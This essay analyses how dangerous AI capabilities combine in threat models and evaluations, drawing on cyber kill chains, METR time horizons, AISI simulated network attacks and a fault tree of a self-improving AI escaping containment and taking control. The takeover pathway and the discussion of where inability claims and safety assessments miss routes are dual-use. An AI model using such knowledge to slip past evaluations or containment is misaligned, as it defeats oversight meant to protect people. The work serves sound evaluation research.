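Security specialists often describe an attack as a chain of stages, with several possible techniques at each. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a seven-stage chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which runs from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. If an attacker must complete every stage but needs only one technique for each, the structure is an "all" rule whose items are "any" rules.

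The tests cover 5, 4, 4, 8, 3, 4 and 4 techniques for the seven stages. Choosing one per stage gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 8 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 30,720 combinations. But there are only seven minimal blocking sets, each consisting of all the techniques for one stage, and the smallest has three members. An assessor can therefore make a sound inability claim without listing every combination, by showing that a system can't perform any of the techniques for one particular stage. This argument requires a complete list of techniques for that stage only.

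The stage must also be necessary. One of the seven stages is installation, in which the attacker leaves something on the victim's machines. A denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with traffic, doesn't require installation, so a system that can't perform that stage could still help with the attack.

Rodriguez and colleagues score a model on each group of related skills by the share of its attempts that succeed. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and related skills, 30% at developing malicious software, 11% at gathering information and 6.25% at exploiting weaknesses. They judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

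An average success rate is informative about an attacker who must attack a particular target, whatever its weaknesses. An attacker who can choose among many targets needs only one success, so the average can greatly understate their chance of succeeding. If a model had an independent 6.25% chance of success against each of 20 targets, it would have about a 72% chance of succeeding against at least one.

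### Bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage of an attack a bottleneck if it significantly hinders the attacker. They chose seven typical kinds of attack from over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then identified the bottlenecks by analysing detailed records of past breaches and asking experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. In their framework, evaluators then test how far an AI model could reduce the cost of the expensive stages.

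A stage of an attack can take a lot of effort without being necessary. For example, an attacker might have two ways to carry out the same attack. The usual way takes 60 units of effort, while the alternative takes 100, of which 70 go to one difficult step.

| Cost of the difficult step | Usual way | Alternative | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
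| 10 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If AI reduces the cost of the difficult step from 70 to 10, the attacker saves 20. An assessor who tested only that step would report a saving of 60, and one who tested only the usual route would report none. If both routes included the difficult step, the attacker would save 60. Bottleneck analysis is therefore sound when every route includes the difficult step, but it can overestimate or underestimate the saving when some routes avoid that step.

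Rodriguez and colleagues compare their collection of typical attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Economists have long known that a fixed basket overstates the cost of living, because shoppers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap. A fixed basket of attacks would overstate attackers' costs for the same reason. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and intend to keep the basket up to date. That should help, but they can't learn of a new route from recorded attacks until someone has used it.

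### Models that include alternatives

Some modellers draw the alternatives explicitly. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for a scenario in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than humans and takes control. Six conditions must all hold:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
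- Someone creates a system that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
- The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

These conditions are necessary partly because Barrett and Baum limit the model to catastrophes from self-improving AI. Below the top level, the model includes alternatives. The starting system could be a simulation of a whole human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital form and running the simulation, or it could have a new design. One such design is below human level in most respects but especially good at coding and AI research, so human-level general ability isn't necessary even in this scenario.

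Several branches also have an "other" node for possibilities nobody has described. Like the category of novel attacks in the cyber template, this node makes the tree complete in principle. But an evaluator can't test a system for "other", so the node is a reminder that routes may be missing and provides no evidence that those routes are closed.

Even careful modellers can confuse "and" with "or". Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they restate this as requiring both failures. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, the probability that containment fails overall would be 75% under "or" and 25% under "and".

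Where they know they are unsure, they label the connection "AND/OR?". Two of these labels concern measures to keep the system's goals safe. Designers could build in four kinds of measure beforehand, and people could take others during self-improvement. Barrett and Baum don't know whether one failure would be enough to make the goals unsafe or whether several protections would have to fail together. They suggest assigning a probability to each possible structure, but give no figures. To see how much is at stake, suppose that each built-in measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, and so do the later measures taken as a whole. The chance of unsafe goals is then:

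| | One built-in failure defeats the built-in protection | All four built-in measures must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Losing either the built-in or the later protection is enough | 97% | 53% |
| Both protections must fail | 47% | 3% |

Giving the four structures equal weight produces an average of 50%. Reporting only that average would omit the range from 3% to 97% that the choice of structure alone could produce.

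More recent modellers have tried to add numbers. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, compare two designs. Murray and others published one of them in 2025, in work associated with SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk. It divides the danger into scenarios and estimates each one separately. For cyberattacks, a simplified version of the calculation is:

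expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × harm per success

Here p₁ to pₙ are the chances of completing each step, given success at the steps before it. AI could increase any of the four factors. Small improvements at each step compound. If the chance of success rises from 50% to 60% at each of five steps, the chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 7.8%.

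Each scenario is conjunctive, and the model allows alternatives only as additional scenarios. The total is too low if the model omits a scenario or requires a step that attackers can skip. Jackson and colleagues add that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. Multiplying the separate success rates therefore gives too low a result, as it does for the correlated capabilities in the technical project. Mistakes in the individual estimates can raise or lower the result, but all three structural mistakes lower it. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. A developer can use such a bound to help compare safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe.

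The other design, from an earlier paper by Jackson and others, is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities with one row for each combination of its direct causes. An event with five yes-or-no causes has 32 rows, just as the project example has 32 profiles. If the rows contain only zeros and ones, the table can express "all", "any", "at least three" or any other fixed rule. Fractions can express the weaker relation in the vault example, where locksmithing helps a thief but isn't necessary. But ten causes require 1,024 rows, and experts usually have to supply many of the numbers. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

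In June 2026, Apollo Research announced a threat map that traces pathways from the use of AI in AI research to loss of control.

### The case for simple lists

The difficulty of building these richer models is a good argument for simple lists. Participants in the workshop doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when data is scarce, because the result can look precise while depending on guesses. Pistillo argues that specific capabilities are easier to test for than loosely worded thresholds, and that naming them makes it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its commitments. A list can also prompt action before a system becomes dangerous, without requiring agreement on probabilities.

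These advantages don't require a single list. Checking all three routes to the technical project takes five tests instead of the three for {P, C, R}, and an auditor can follow three short lists as easily as one. If someone discovers a fourth route, the developer can add a fourth list and leave the others unchanged.

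## What do experiments show about how real AI capabilities combine?

Threat modellers mostly choose between "all", "any" and "at least k" by judgement. Experiments offer some evidence about which rule real tasks follow, but most measure how often an AI system or a person succeeds, and different rules can produce the same success rate.

### Long tasks as chains of steps

AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and act on their own over many steps, succeed less often at long tasks than at short ones. The simplest explanation is that a longer task has more steps and every step has to succeed.

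The research organisation METR collected the data that people use to test this idea. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software engineering, and times human experts on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts each agent's success rate from how long the experts took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate, and is shorter.

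Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task takes. The chance of success then declines like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. An "all" rule has this effect if tasks consist of many small, independent steps with a constant risk of failure per minute. Under these conditions, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is always log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32.

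Ord's curve fitted METR's original 170 tasks about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, a pure chain predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

The prediction was much less accurate for a later agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put that agent's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. A pure chain predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times as long. However, the 50% horizon is very uncertain. METR (2026), announcing an enlarged set of tasks, gives a range of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the original estimate. A chain would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes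 at the bottom of that range.

Some of the gap may come from the curve rather than the agent. METR fits a curve on the assumption that failures on very short tasks are extremely rare, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and widen the gap between the two horizons. METR (2026) tested this in a research note by treating every task under 15 minutes as a success for a newer agent, Claude Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Across recent agents, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If the largest of both changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% and 80% horizons would be about 188 and 54 minutes, and their ratio would be 0.29, close to that of a pure chain.

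### Mixed difficulty and recovery from errors

Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, and this alone could explain the gap. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of the tasks at every length and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Every task is then a pure chain, but the agent would still succeed on about 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR estimated for Opus 4.5. At 27 minutes, most failures come from the hard tasks. At nearly five hours, the agent fails almost all the hard tasks but still completes most of the easy ones.

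Tasks that take people about the same time can vary a lot in difficulty for AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at all the repeated runs in METR's enlarged data. An agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only the time a task takes people affected the result.

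Recovery from errors is the other common explanation, but it changes the ratio between the horizons only if the agent gets better or worse at avoiding or repairing mistakes as the task goes on. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps and repairs four out of five. The risk of a fatal error drops to 1% per step, and the half-life rises from about 14 steps to 69. The ratio stays at 0.32 because the risk is lower but still constant.

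Hamilton (2026) looked for such a change by fitting a curve with an extra parameter, κ. The risk of failure is constant during a task if κ is 1, and falls if κ is lower. He found values below 1 for every agent, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and gave up the assumption of a constant rate. But even a κ of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, and a horizon of 27 minutes would require a κ of about 0.48. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate for this agent was no lower than for the others.

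A κ below 1 doesn't show that risk falls during a task, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves it for the curves that METR and Hamilton use and proposes a test based on repeated runs. If risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a similar two-hour task. The test measures how often two runs of a task both succeed, then finds the task length at which a single run succeeds equally often. That length is double the original task's length if risk is constant, more than double if risk falls during a task, and less than double if it rises.

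Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any agent. For the five strongest agents in METR's original data, the results suggested rising risk. In the enlarged data, this finding depended on how METR had obtained the human times. It disappeared for all ten of the strongest agents when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed. The test also requires repeated runs to be independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks to be the same at every length, and METR's data aren't enough to confirm either condition. Even clear evidence of rising risk could mean either that mistakes accumulate or that the difficulty of a task for an AI agent grows faster than the time it takes a person.

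The data are thus compatible with chains in which every step must succeed, provided that some chains are harder than others. The data also provide little evidence about what each step requires. If an agent had a second, equally good method for every step but never needed it, its success rates would match those of a pure chain, yet removing the first method would not change them.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

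The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, so its structure is more explicit than that of most of METR's tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

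In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

If each of the 32 steps had to succeed once, with equal and independent chances, 3 successes in 10 runs would imply a success rate of about 96.3% per step, since 0.963³² is about 0.3. Six in 10 would imply 98.4%. Under an "all" rule, a small improvement per step can therefore double the success rate of the whole. But with only 10 runs, the older checkpoint's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be luck.

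The step counts suggest that some of the later steps are much harder than the earlier ones, so that runs tend to get far and then fail. If all steps were equally hard and each run stopped at its first failure, a model that finished 30% of its runs would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. A model that averaged 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, would finish about one run in five, but no model before Mythos Preview had finished any. With so few runs, chance could also explain both differences.

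The equal-steps calculation also assumes that each step can succeed in only one way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones, which AISI uses to score progress. Suppose that only the milestones are necessary and the steps within them can vary. Or suppose, going further, that there are two independent and equally promising methods for reaching each milestone. The required success rates are then quite different:

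| Completed runs | Each of 32 steps | Each of 9 milestones | Each of two methods per milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 96.3% | 87.5% | 65% |
| 6 in 10 | 98.4% | 94.5% | 77% |

An assessor who tested individual methods and found a success rate of 65% would conclude from the first column that the model had almost no chance of completing the attack (0.65³² is about one in a million). The same model would complete it in three runs out of ten under the last column. Completion rates don't show which column is right. To find out, evaluators would have to record the methods used in successful runs, or block one method and see whether the model still finishes.

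The simulated network may also have been easier to attack than a real one. As The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out, it had no active defenders or security monitoring, so avoiding detection was not a prerequisite, although it may be one against a well-defended company.

### Are repeated attempts an "any of" rule?

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. By the earlier formula for "any" rules, if each of five independent attempts has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%.

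An agent's attempts at the same task are not independent, because a task that was too hard on the first try is usually still too hard on the second. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), an agent made three fresh attempts at each of 29 game-development tasks.

| Attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| 3 | 62.1% | 76.1% |

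Ten tasks were solved on all three attempts, eight on one or two, and eleven on none. If attempts were independent, only one or two tasks would have been solved all three times. METR describes a similar pattern for GPT-5, with roughly a third of tasks in each group. If the agent in METR's example solves tasks in the middle group half the time, it solves 50% of all tasks with one attempt at each and about 66% with five. The formula for independent attempts predicts 97% with five.

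*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the formula exaggerates the benefit of repetition whenever the chance of success differs between tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows why the gains also slow down. Models solve the easier tasks early, so later attempts matter mainly for tasks with a very small chance of success. If there are many such tasks, the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where a smaller α means more very hard tasks. When α is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts, so going from 10 attempts to 40 halves it, and going from 40 to 160 halves it again. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had found a related pattern of slow, steady gains for most of the models and tasks it examined.

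A few failures don't rule out eventual success either. The eleven tasks that failed three times might have no chance of success, or a 5% chance per attempt. At 5%, all three attempts would fail 86% of the time, but fifty attempts would include a success 92% of the time. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that if evaluators run every task n times, they can only narrow the success rate for more than n attempts to a range, even with unlimited tasks. To claim that a system can't do something, a developer therefore needs to test at least as many attempts as an attacker could make, or argue that further attempts wouldn't help.

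Repeated attempts also differ from alternative routes. In the earlier project example, a system that can only plan and code has no route to the target, so trying again doesn't help. Gaining the ability to recruit people would give it a route. Removing a capability that a route requires blocks every attempt along that route, whereas limiting the number of attempts leaves the route open. In practice the two can overlap, because an agent may try a different method the second time. A rise in success over several attempts could therefore come from better luck with one method or from a switch to another.

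The effect of repetition also depends on where in a task it happens. Suppose a task has 32 steps, each with a 90% chance of success. One run succeeds 3.4% of the time, and at least one of two complete runs succeeds 6.7% of the time. If the agent can instead retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole run 72%. This requires that the agent detect the failure and that the failed step did no lasting damage. Against an alert defender, a failed attempt might make the next one harder.

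### Novices in a laboratory

Tests of AI agents leave out the people who might use them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial of whether AI assistance helps novices with laboratory biology. The trial had 153 participants, and they describe it as the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. They also registered their analysis plan before learning who had received AI assistance, so they could not choose the analysis with the most striking result.

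The motivation was that the strongest AI models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but such tests don't show whether a novice can get useful advice out of a model or carry it out correctly over a long project.

In the group with AI assistance, 5.2% of participants completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of the control group. These figures correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. A difference of one person is no evidence that AI assistance did harm. If assistance had doubled the control group's rate to 13%, the probability of four or fewer successes in the assisted group would have been about 2%. But the control group's rate is based on only five successes, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit.

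The result is good evidence against a short route in which a novice needs only information from a mid-2025 model. If that were enough, most of the assisted group would have succeeded, but about 95% didn't. They may have lacked manual skill, time, persistence, or the ability to ask the model the right questions and recognise a bad answer. Each of these would be a different prerequisite, and the completion rates alone don't show which were missing.

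People disagree about whether hands-on skill is a necessary step. Those who think it is argue that laboratory work depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words and that people gain mainly by practice. If so, improving written advice would not supply the missing skill. The low completion rates in both groups fit this view.

Those who disagree accept that someone has to do the work competently, but argue that this person need not start with the skill. An AI model might coach a novice through repeated practice, which is one of the concerns that led to the trial, or a novice could work with someone experienced. The trial's few successes give this view limited support, since nine participants who began as novices completed the work. They presumably learned the skills they needed along the way, or happened to need very little skill.

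Much of this disagreement depends on whose capabilities are in the profile. A group can need someone with hands-on skill, but it doesn't matter which member has it. The trial is evidence about novices assisted by mid-2025 models. It doesn't show what a group with an experienced member could do, or whether newer models would help novices more. An assessor who used it to clear such a group, or a much stronger model, would be treating one failed route as a blocking set.

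### Having the parts and combining them

The laboratory result raises the broader question of whether a system that has every skill on a list can use them together. Several teams have tested this on small language models, where they can control what the model learns.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training models on single skills with training them on combined tasks, rewarding correct answers in both cases. The researchers then tested both groups on problems that require several different skills in sequence, where the result of one step has to be put into the right form for the next. Training on single skills brought little or no improvement over the original models, while training on combined tasks clearly helped. The results were similar for two models, with seven and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers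 inside a model).

Training on combined problems can improve a model's accuracy on longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models of four sizes on problems made by joining two simpler ones, then tested them on problems made from three. The smallest model scored 69%, compared with 40% when trained only on the simple problems, and the largest scored 78%, compared with 58%. The models may have learned to combine skills in general. They may also have benefited from an indirect check on their intermediate work, because a model has to get the first part of a joined problem right before it can solve the second.

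*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) taught a one-billion-parameter model separate skills first, then rewarded it for solving tasks that combined them. The model scored 37% on kinds of combinations it had not seen in training. Models that learned directly from worked examples of combined tasks did worse on these unfamiliar combinations but better on familiar ones. The separate skills therefore look like prerequisites for new combinations, while a model can manage familiar ones by learning the whole pattern instead.

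How the parts fit together also affects difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The expressions (a + b) × (c + d) and a + (b × (c + d)) use the same operations, but the first splits the work into two equal halves and the second nests one step inside another. Models learned the balanced kind earlier and remained unreliable on some of the nested kinds. If we listed only the skills "can add" and "can multiply", we would wrongly expect both expressions to be equally reachable.

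*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that success at combining skills from examples depended on recognising that a task was a combination and matching each skill to the right step. If this is a separate ability, a capability model that lists only the component skills omits a prerequisite and overstates what the system can do. Omitting alternative routes has the opposite effect of understating what the system can do.

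The missing ability need not be inside the AI model, however. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) gave models tasks that require one visual skill followed by one verbal skill, such as reading something from an image and then answering a question about it. The researchers compared the ordinary approach, in which a model does everything in one go, with a set-up that calls the same model twice and passes the first answer to the second call. The models did not combine the two skills as well on their own as this simple arrangement did for them. If A and B are the two skills, K is the ability to combine them, and F is outside software that does the combining, the rule is:

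T = A ∧ B ∧ (K ∨ F)

Both skills are in the shared core, but K is not. A developer who tested the model alone and found that it lacked K would conclude that T was out of reach, but a user could bring T within reach with a few lines of code.

Outside help can also replace part of a skill. *SkillComposer* (2026) trains a language model to write, improve and merge reusable instructions while it works, and to draw on this library in later tasks. The method did better than the alternatives on three sets of agent and programming tasks, but the tests covered only two models from one family. The instructions may have supplied knowledge that the models lacked, or reminded them to use knowledge they already had. To tell these apart, evaluators would first have to show that a model reliably fails at a skill without the library, however they prompt it.

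Even ordinary testing software can affect an agent's performance. When METR moved the same tasks from one system for running agents to another, GPT-4o's 50% horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78. Both agents' average scores also fell by a statistically significant amount. Three other agents showed no clear change, so the first system seems to have compensated for a weakness that only some agents had. An assessor who wants to rule out a dangerous capability therefore has to test the model with the best tools and software that a user could realistically add, because any of them may let the model complete a route that it can't complete alone.

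## Why do experts find it hard to state the dependencies?

Suppose an assessor knows which five capabilities bear on a target and asks an expert how they combine. If the expert can only name required capabilities, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, since each capability is either required or not. If the expert can give any monotone rule, there are 7,581. With six capabilities, the figures are 64 and 7,828,354. The larger figures are called Dedekind numbers, and they grow so fast that mathematicians have computed them only up to nine capabilities.

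For two capabilities, A and B, the six monotone rules are "always", "A", "B", "A and B", "A or B" and "never". A list of requirements can express the first four (an empty list means "always") but not "A or B".

In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer eliminates no more than half of the remaining rules. Identifying one rule out of 7,581 can therefore take at least 13 questions, and one out of 7,828,354 at least 23. These counts are for a single target and assume that the expert never makes a mistake.

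### What a list of requirements leaves out

An assessor who asks "what does this target require?" will get a list, whatever the true structure is. The technical project has the routes {P, C, R}, {P, H} and {P, S, R}, so the strictly correct answer is planning (P) alone, the only capability in all three. An expert may instead name the usual route, "planning, coding and research", and the assessor can't tell whether a list gives the strict requirements or the usual route. If any three of five capabilities are enough, no single one is required, so the expert has to leave the list empty or include capabilities the target doesn't strictly need.

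In *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces*, Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues (1990) describe the same difficulty in school mathematics. A student who can solve three linear equations in three unknowns may know about determinants, how to invert a matrix, how to add and subtract the equations to eliminate unknowns, or any combination of these. They therefore rejected the simplest version of knowledge space theory, which gives each problem a single list of prerequisites, as "certainly absurd in general".

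### Asking what a failure rules out

Their alternative is to ask experienced teachers whether a student who has just got every problem in some set wrong is practically certain to fail a particular further problem too. The teachers disregard careless errors and lucky guesses when they answer.

For capabilities, a "yes" means that a system lacking everything in the set cannot have the target capability, so the set contains a blocking set. An expert on the technical project should answer yes for a system that can neither recruit people nor do research, but no for one that can neither recruit people nor code, because specialist software could do the coding. Koppen and Doignon (1990) proved that a full set of correct answers determines the whole structure, including alternative prerequisites.

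An assessor who asks about one missing capability at a time learns only the shared core. A system that can't plan will fail the project, but a system that lacks just one of the other four capabilities might not. To find out that recruiting and research can't both be missing, the assessor has to ask about both together.

The number of combinations makes the dependencies hard to state. With m problems there are m × (2^(m−1) − 1) questions to ask, which is 75 for five problems and over 200 million for 24. Falmagne and colleagues' QUERY procedure starts with questions about single failures and infers as many later answers as it can from earlier ones.

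They illustrate it with five problems, including a long multiplication, a multiplication of decimals and a word problem about three people's ages. Suppose the teacher says that a student who fails the long multiplication will also fail the word problem. This settles 13 other questions:

- Seven of them are about students who fail the long multiplication and something else as well. Such students will also fail the word problem, so the answer is yes.
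- The other six get a "no". For example, the teacher has already said that failing the long multiplication doesn't entail failing the decimals. If failing the word problem did entail it, then failing the long multiplication would too, by way of the word problem.

In this example, the researcher has the right structure after 20 questions and knows after 29 that no questions remain. The teacher is imaginary and perfectly consistent.

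Falmagne and colleagues also report a real application to 24 problems in high school algebra. One expert, Maria Kambouri, answered 196 of the 552 questions about single failures, which reduced the conceivable combinations of solved problems from 16,777,216 to 949. Questions about combined failures then reduced them to 312. Without those questions, the model would have had one list of prerequisites for each problem. Kambouri spent about seven hours on the task. She also helped the group analyse its student data, so she probably understood the questions better than most teachers would.

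### How reliable are the answers?

QUERY requires experts to judge what is "practically certain", and people use such words too freely. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. A lecture on probability and odds reduced this overconfidence only somewhat.

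Inferring answers from earlier ones saves time but spreads mistakes. If the teacher was wrong about the long multiplication, the researcher discards eight of the 32 possible combinations and never asks the questions that might have exposed the error. *A Practical Procedure to Build a Knowledge Structure* identifies this sensitivity to mistakes as one of two main weaknesses of relying on experts. The other is that an expert's picture of the subject may differ greatly from how the students' knowledge is organised.

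According to *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015), experts also give useful answers when asked what else a student who fails one problem would fail, but less reliable answers when the student has failed several. Only the questions about combined failures reveal alternative prerequisites. The builders of ALEKS, a computer system that assesses students' knowledge, therefore estimate the answers to those questions from students' results. They count an answer as "yes" if nearly every student who fails two particular problems also fails a third. In subjects with several hundred problems, adding the questions about pairs removed 99% of the false combinations that the single-failure questions had left in. Assessors of dangerous AI capabilities have no comparable set of results.

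Asking more experts raises the problem of how to combine their answers. *Learning Sequences* (2008) warns that two experts may describe quite different prerequisite structures for the same concepts. It suggests merging them into a model that keeps every combination of knowledge that any expert considers possible, plus any combination formed by joining these together. In the merged model, lacking certain concepts rules out the target only if every expert agrees that it does. The model will probably allow far more combinations than it should.

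For a safety assessment, merging opinions this way is much better than requiring everything that anyone mentions, but it can't correct an omission that all the experts share. If one expert knows only the project route {P, H} and another knows only {P, C, R}, both will call a system safe if it can neither recruit nor code, because neither has thought of the specialist software.

### Missing branches are easy to overlook

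An assessor may rely on experts who review a finished diagram to notice what it leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice such omissions, using a diagram of the reasons a car fails to start. One group of college students saw six main causes and a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six causes, plus the "other" branch. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, and the instructions warned that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

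The group that saw the full diagram attributed 7.8 out of 100 failures to "other". One shortened diagram left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Judging by the full-diagram group's estimates, "other" should have risen to 46.8, but it rose only to about 16. The students assigned about 30 of the 39 missing failures to the three causes still shown.

A second experiment gave the same result, and people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they showed it as two branches instead of one.

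Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may think of them but count them under a visible branch, for example by treating an ignition fault as an electrical fault (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility). Prompting people's memories would help with the first problem, clearer definitions with the second, and a frank account of where the diagram came from with the third.

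The mechanics who estimated how often cars fail to start had a task much like reviewing a threat model, though different from stating what an attack requires. They also had far more experience with cars than anyone has with dangerous AI systems.

### Judging "and" and "or"

People misjudge how branches combine even when they know every branch. In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. The events were draws from bags of coloured marbles, and each marble went back in the bag before the next draw.

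| Event | True chance |
|---|---|
| Seven red marbles in seven draws, from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| One red marble in one draw, from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| At least one red marble in seven draws, from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven-in-a-row bet to the single draw, and the single draw to the at-least-one bet, so they chose the worse bet both times. The usual explanation is that they start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it far enough. Because the true chances are close together, the choices show the direction of the error better than its size. If experts on AI make the same error, they will overestimate the chance of completing a route with many steps and underestimate the chance that at least one of many routes succeeds.

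In their 1994 support theory, Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge a description of an event rather than the event itself, and that they give a general description less weight than the total they give its parts when judging them separately. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. By the same reasoning, "the system finds some other way" will seem less likely than the same possibility broken down into recruiting people, buying software and so on.

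Sloman and colleagues complicated this advice in 2004, when they found in experiments that listing atypical examples can make people think an event less likely than listing none. An assessor who illustrates "other routes" with two far-fetched examples could therefore make experts take the whole category less seriously.

### What is harder about AI

Unlike a mechanic, who has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start, experts have never seen an AI system cause a catastrophe, so they have to reason from human attacks and accidents. Slovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Experts who know the history of cyberattacks or bioterrorism may likewise treat the methods in that history as the only ones possible.

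Some of what experts know about prerequisites is knowledge about how people learn. Falmagne and colleagues point out that someone who can name five of the nine US Supreme Court justices almost certainly knows who the vice president is. The two facts are not logically connected, but people who follow politics closely enough to know the justices pick up the other fact too. An AI system learns differently, and may have an advanced skill without the elementary one that always precedes it in people. The Gemini model that solved a hard security puzzle but failed half of the easy ones is a small example. A system can also use methods that no person would have the patience for, such as trying ten thousand variations of a procedure. A biologist who says that a task is impossible without good judgement may mean that it is impossible for someone who can make only a few attempts.

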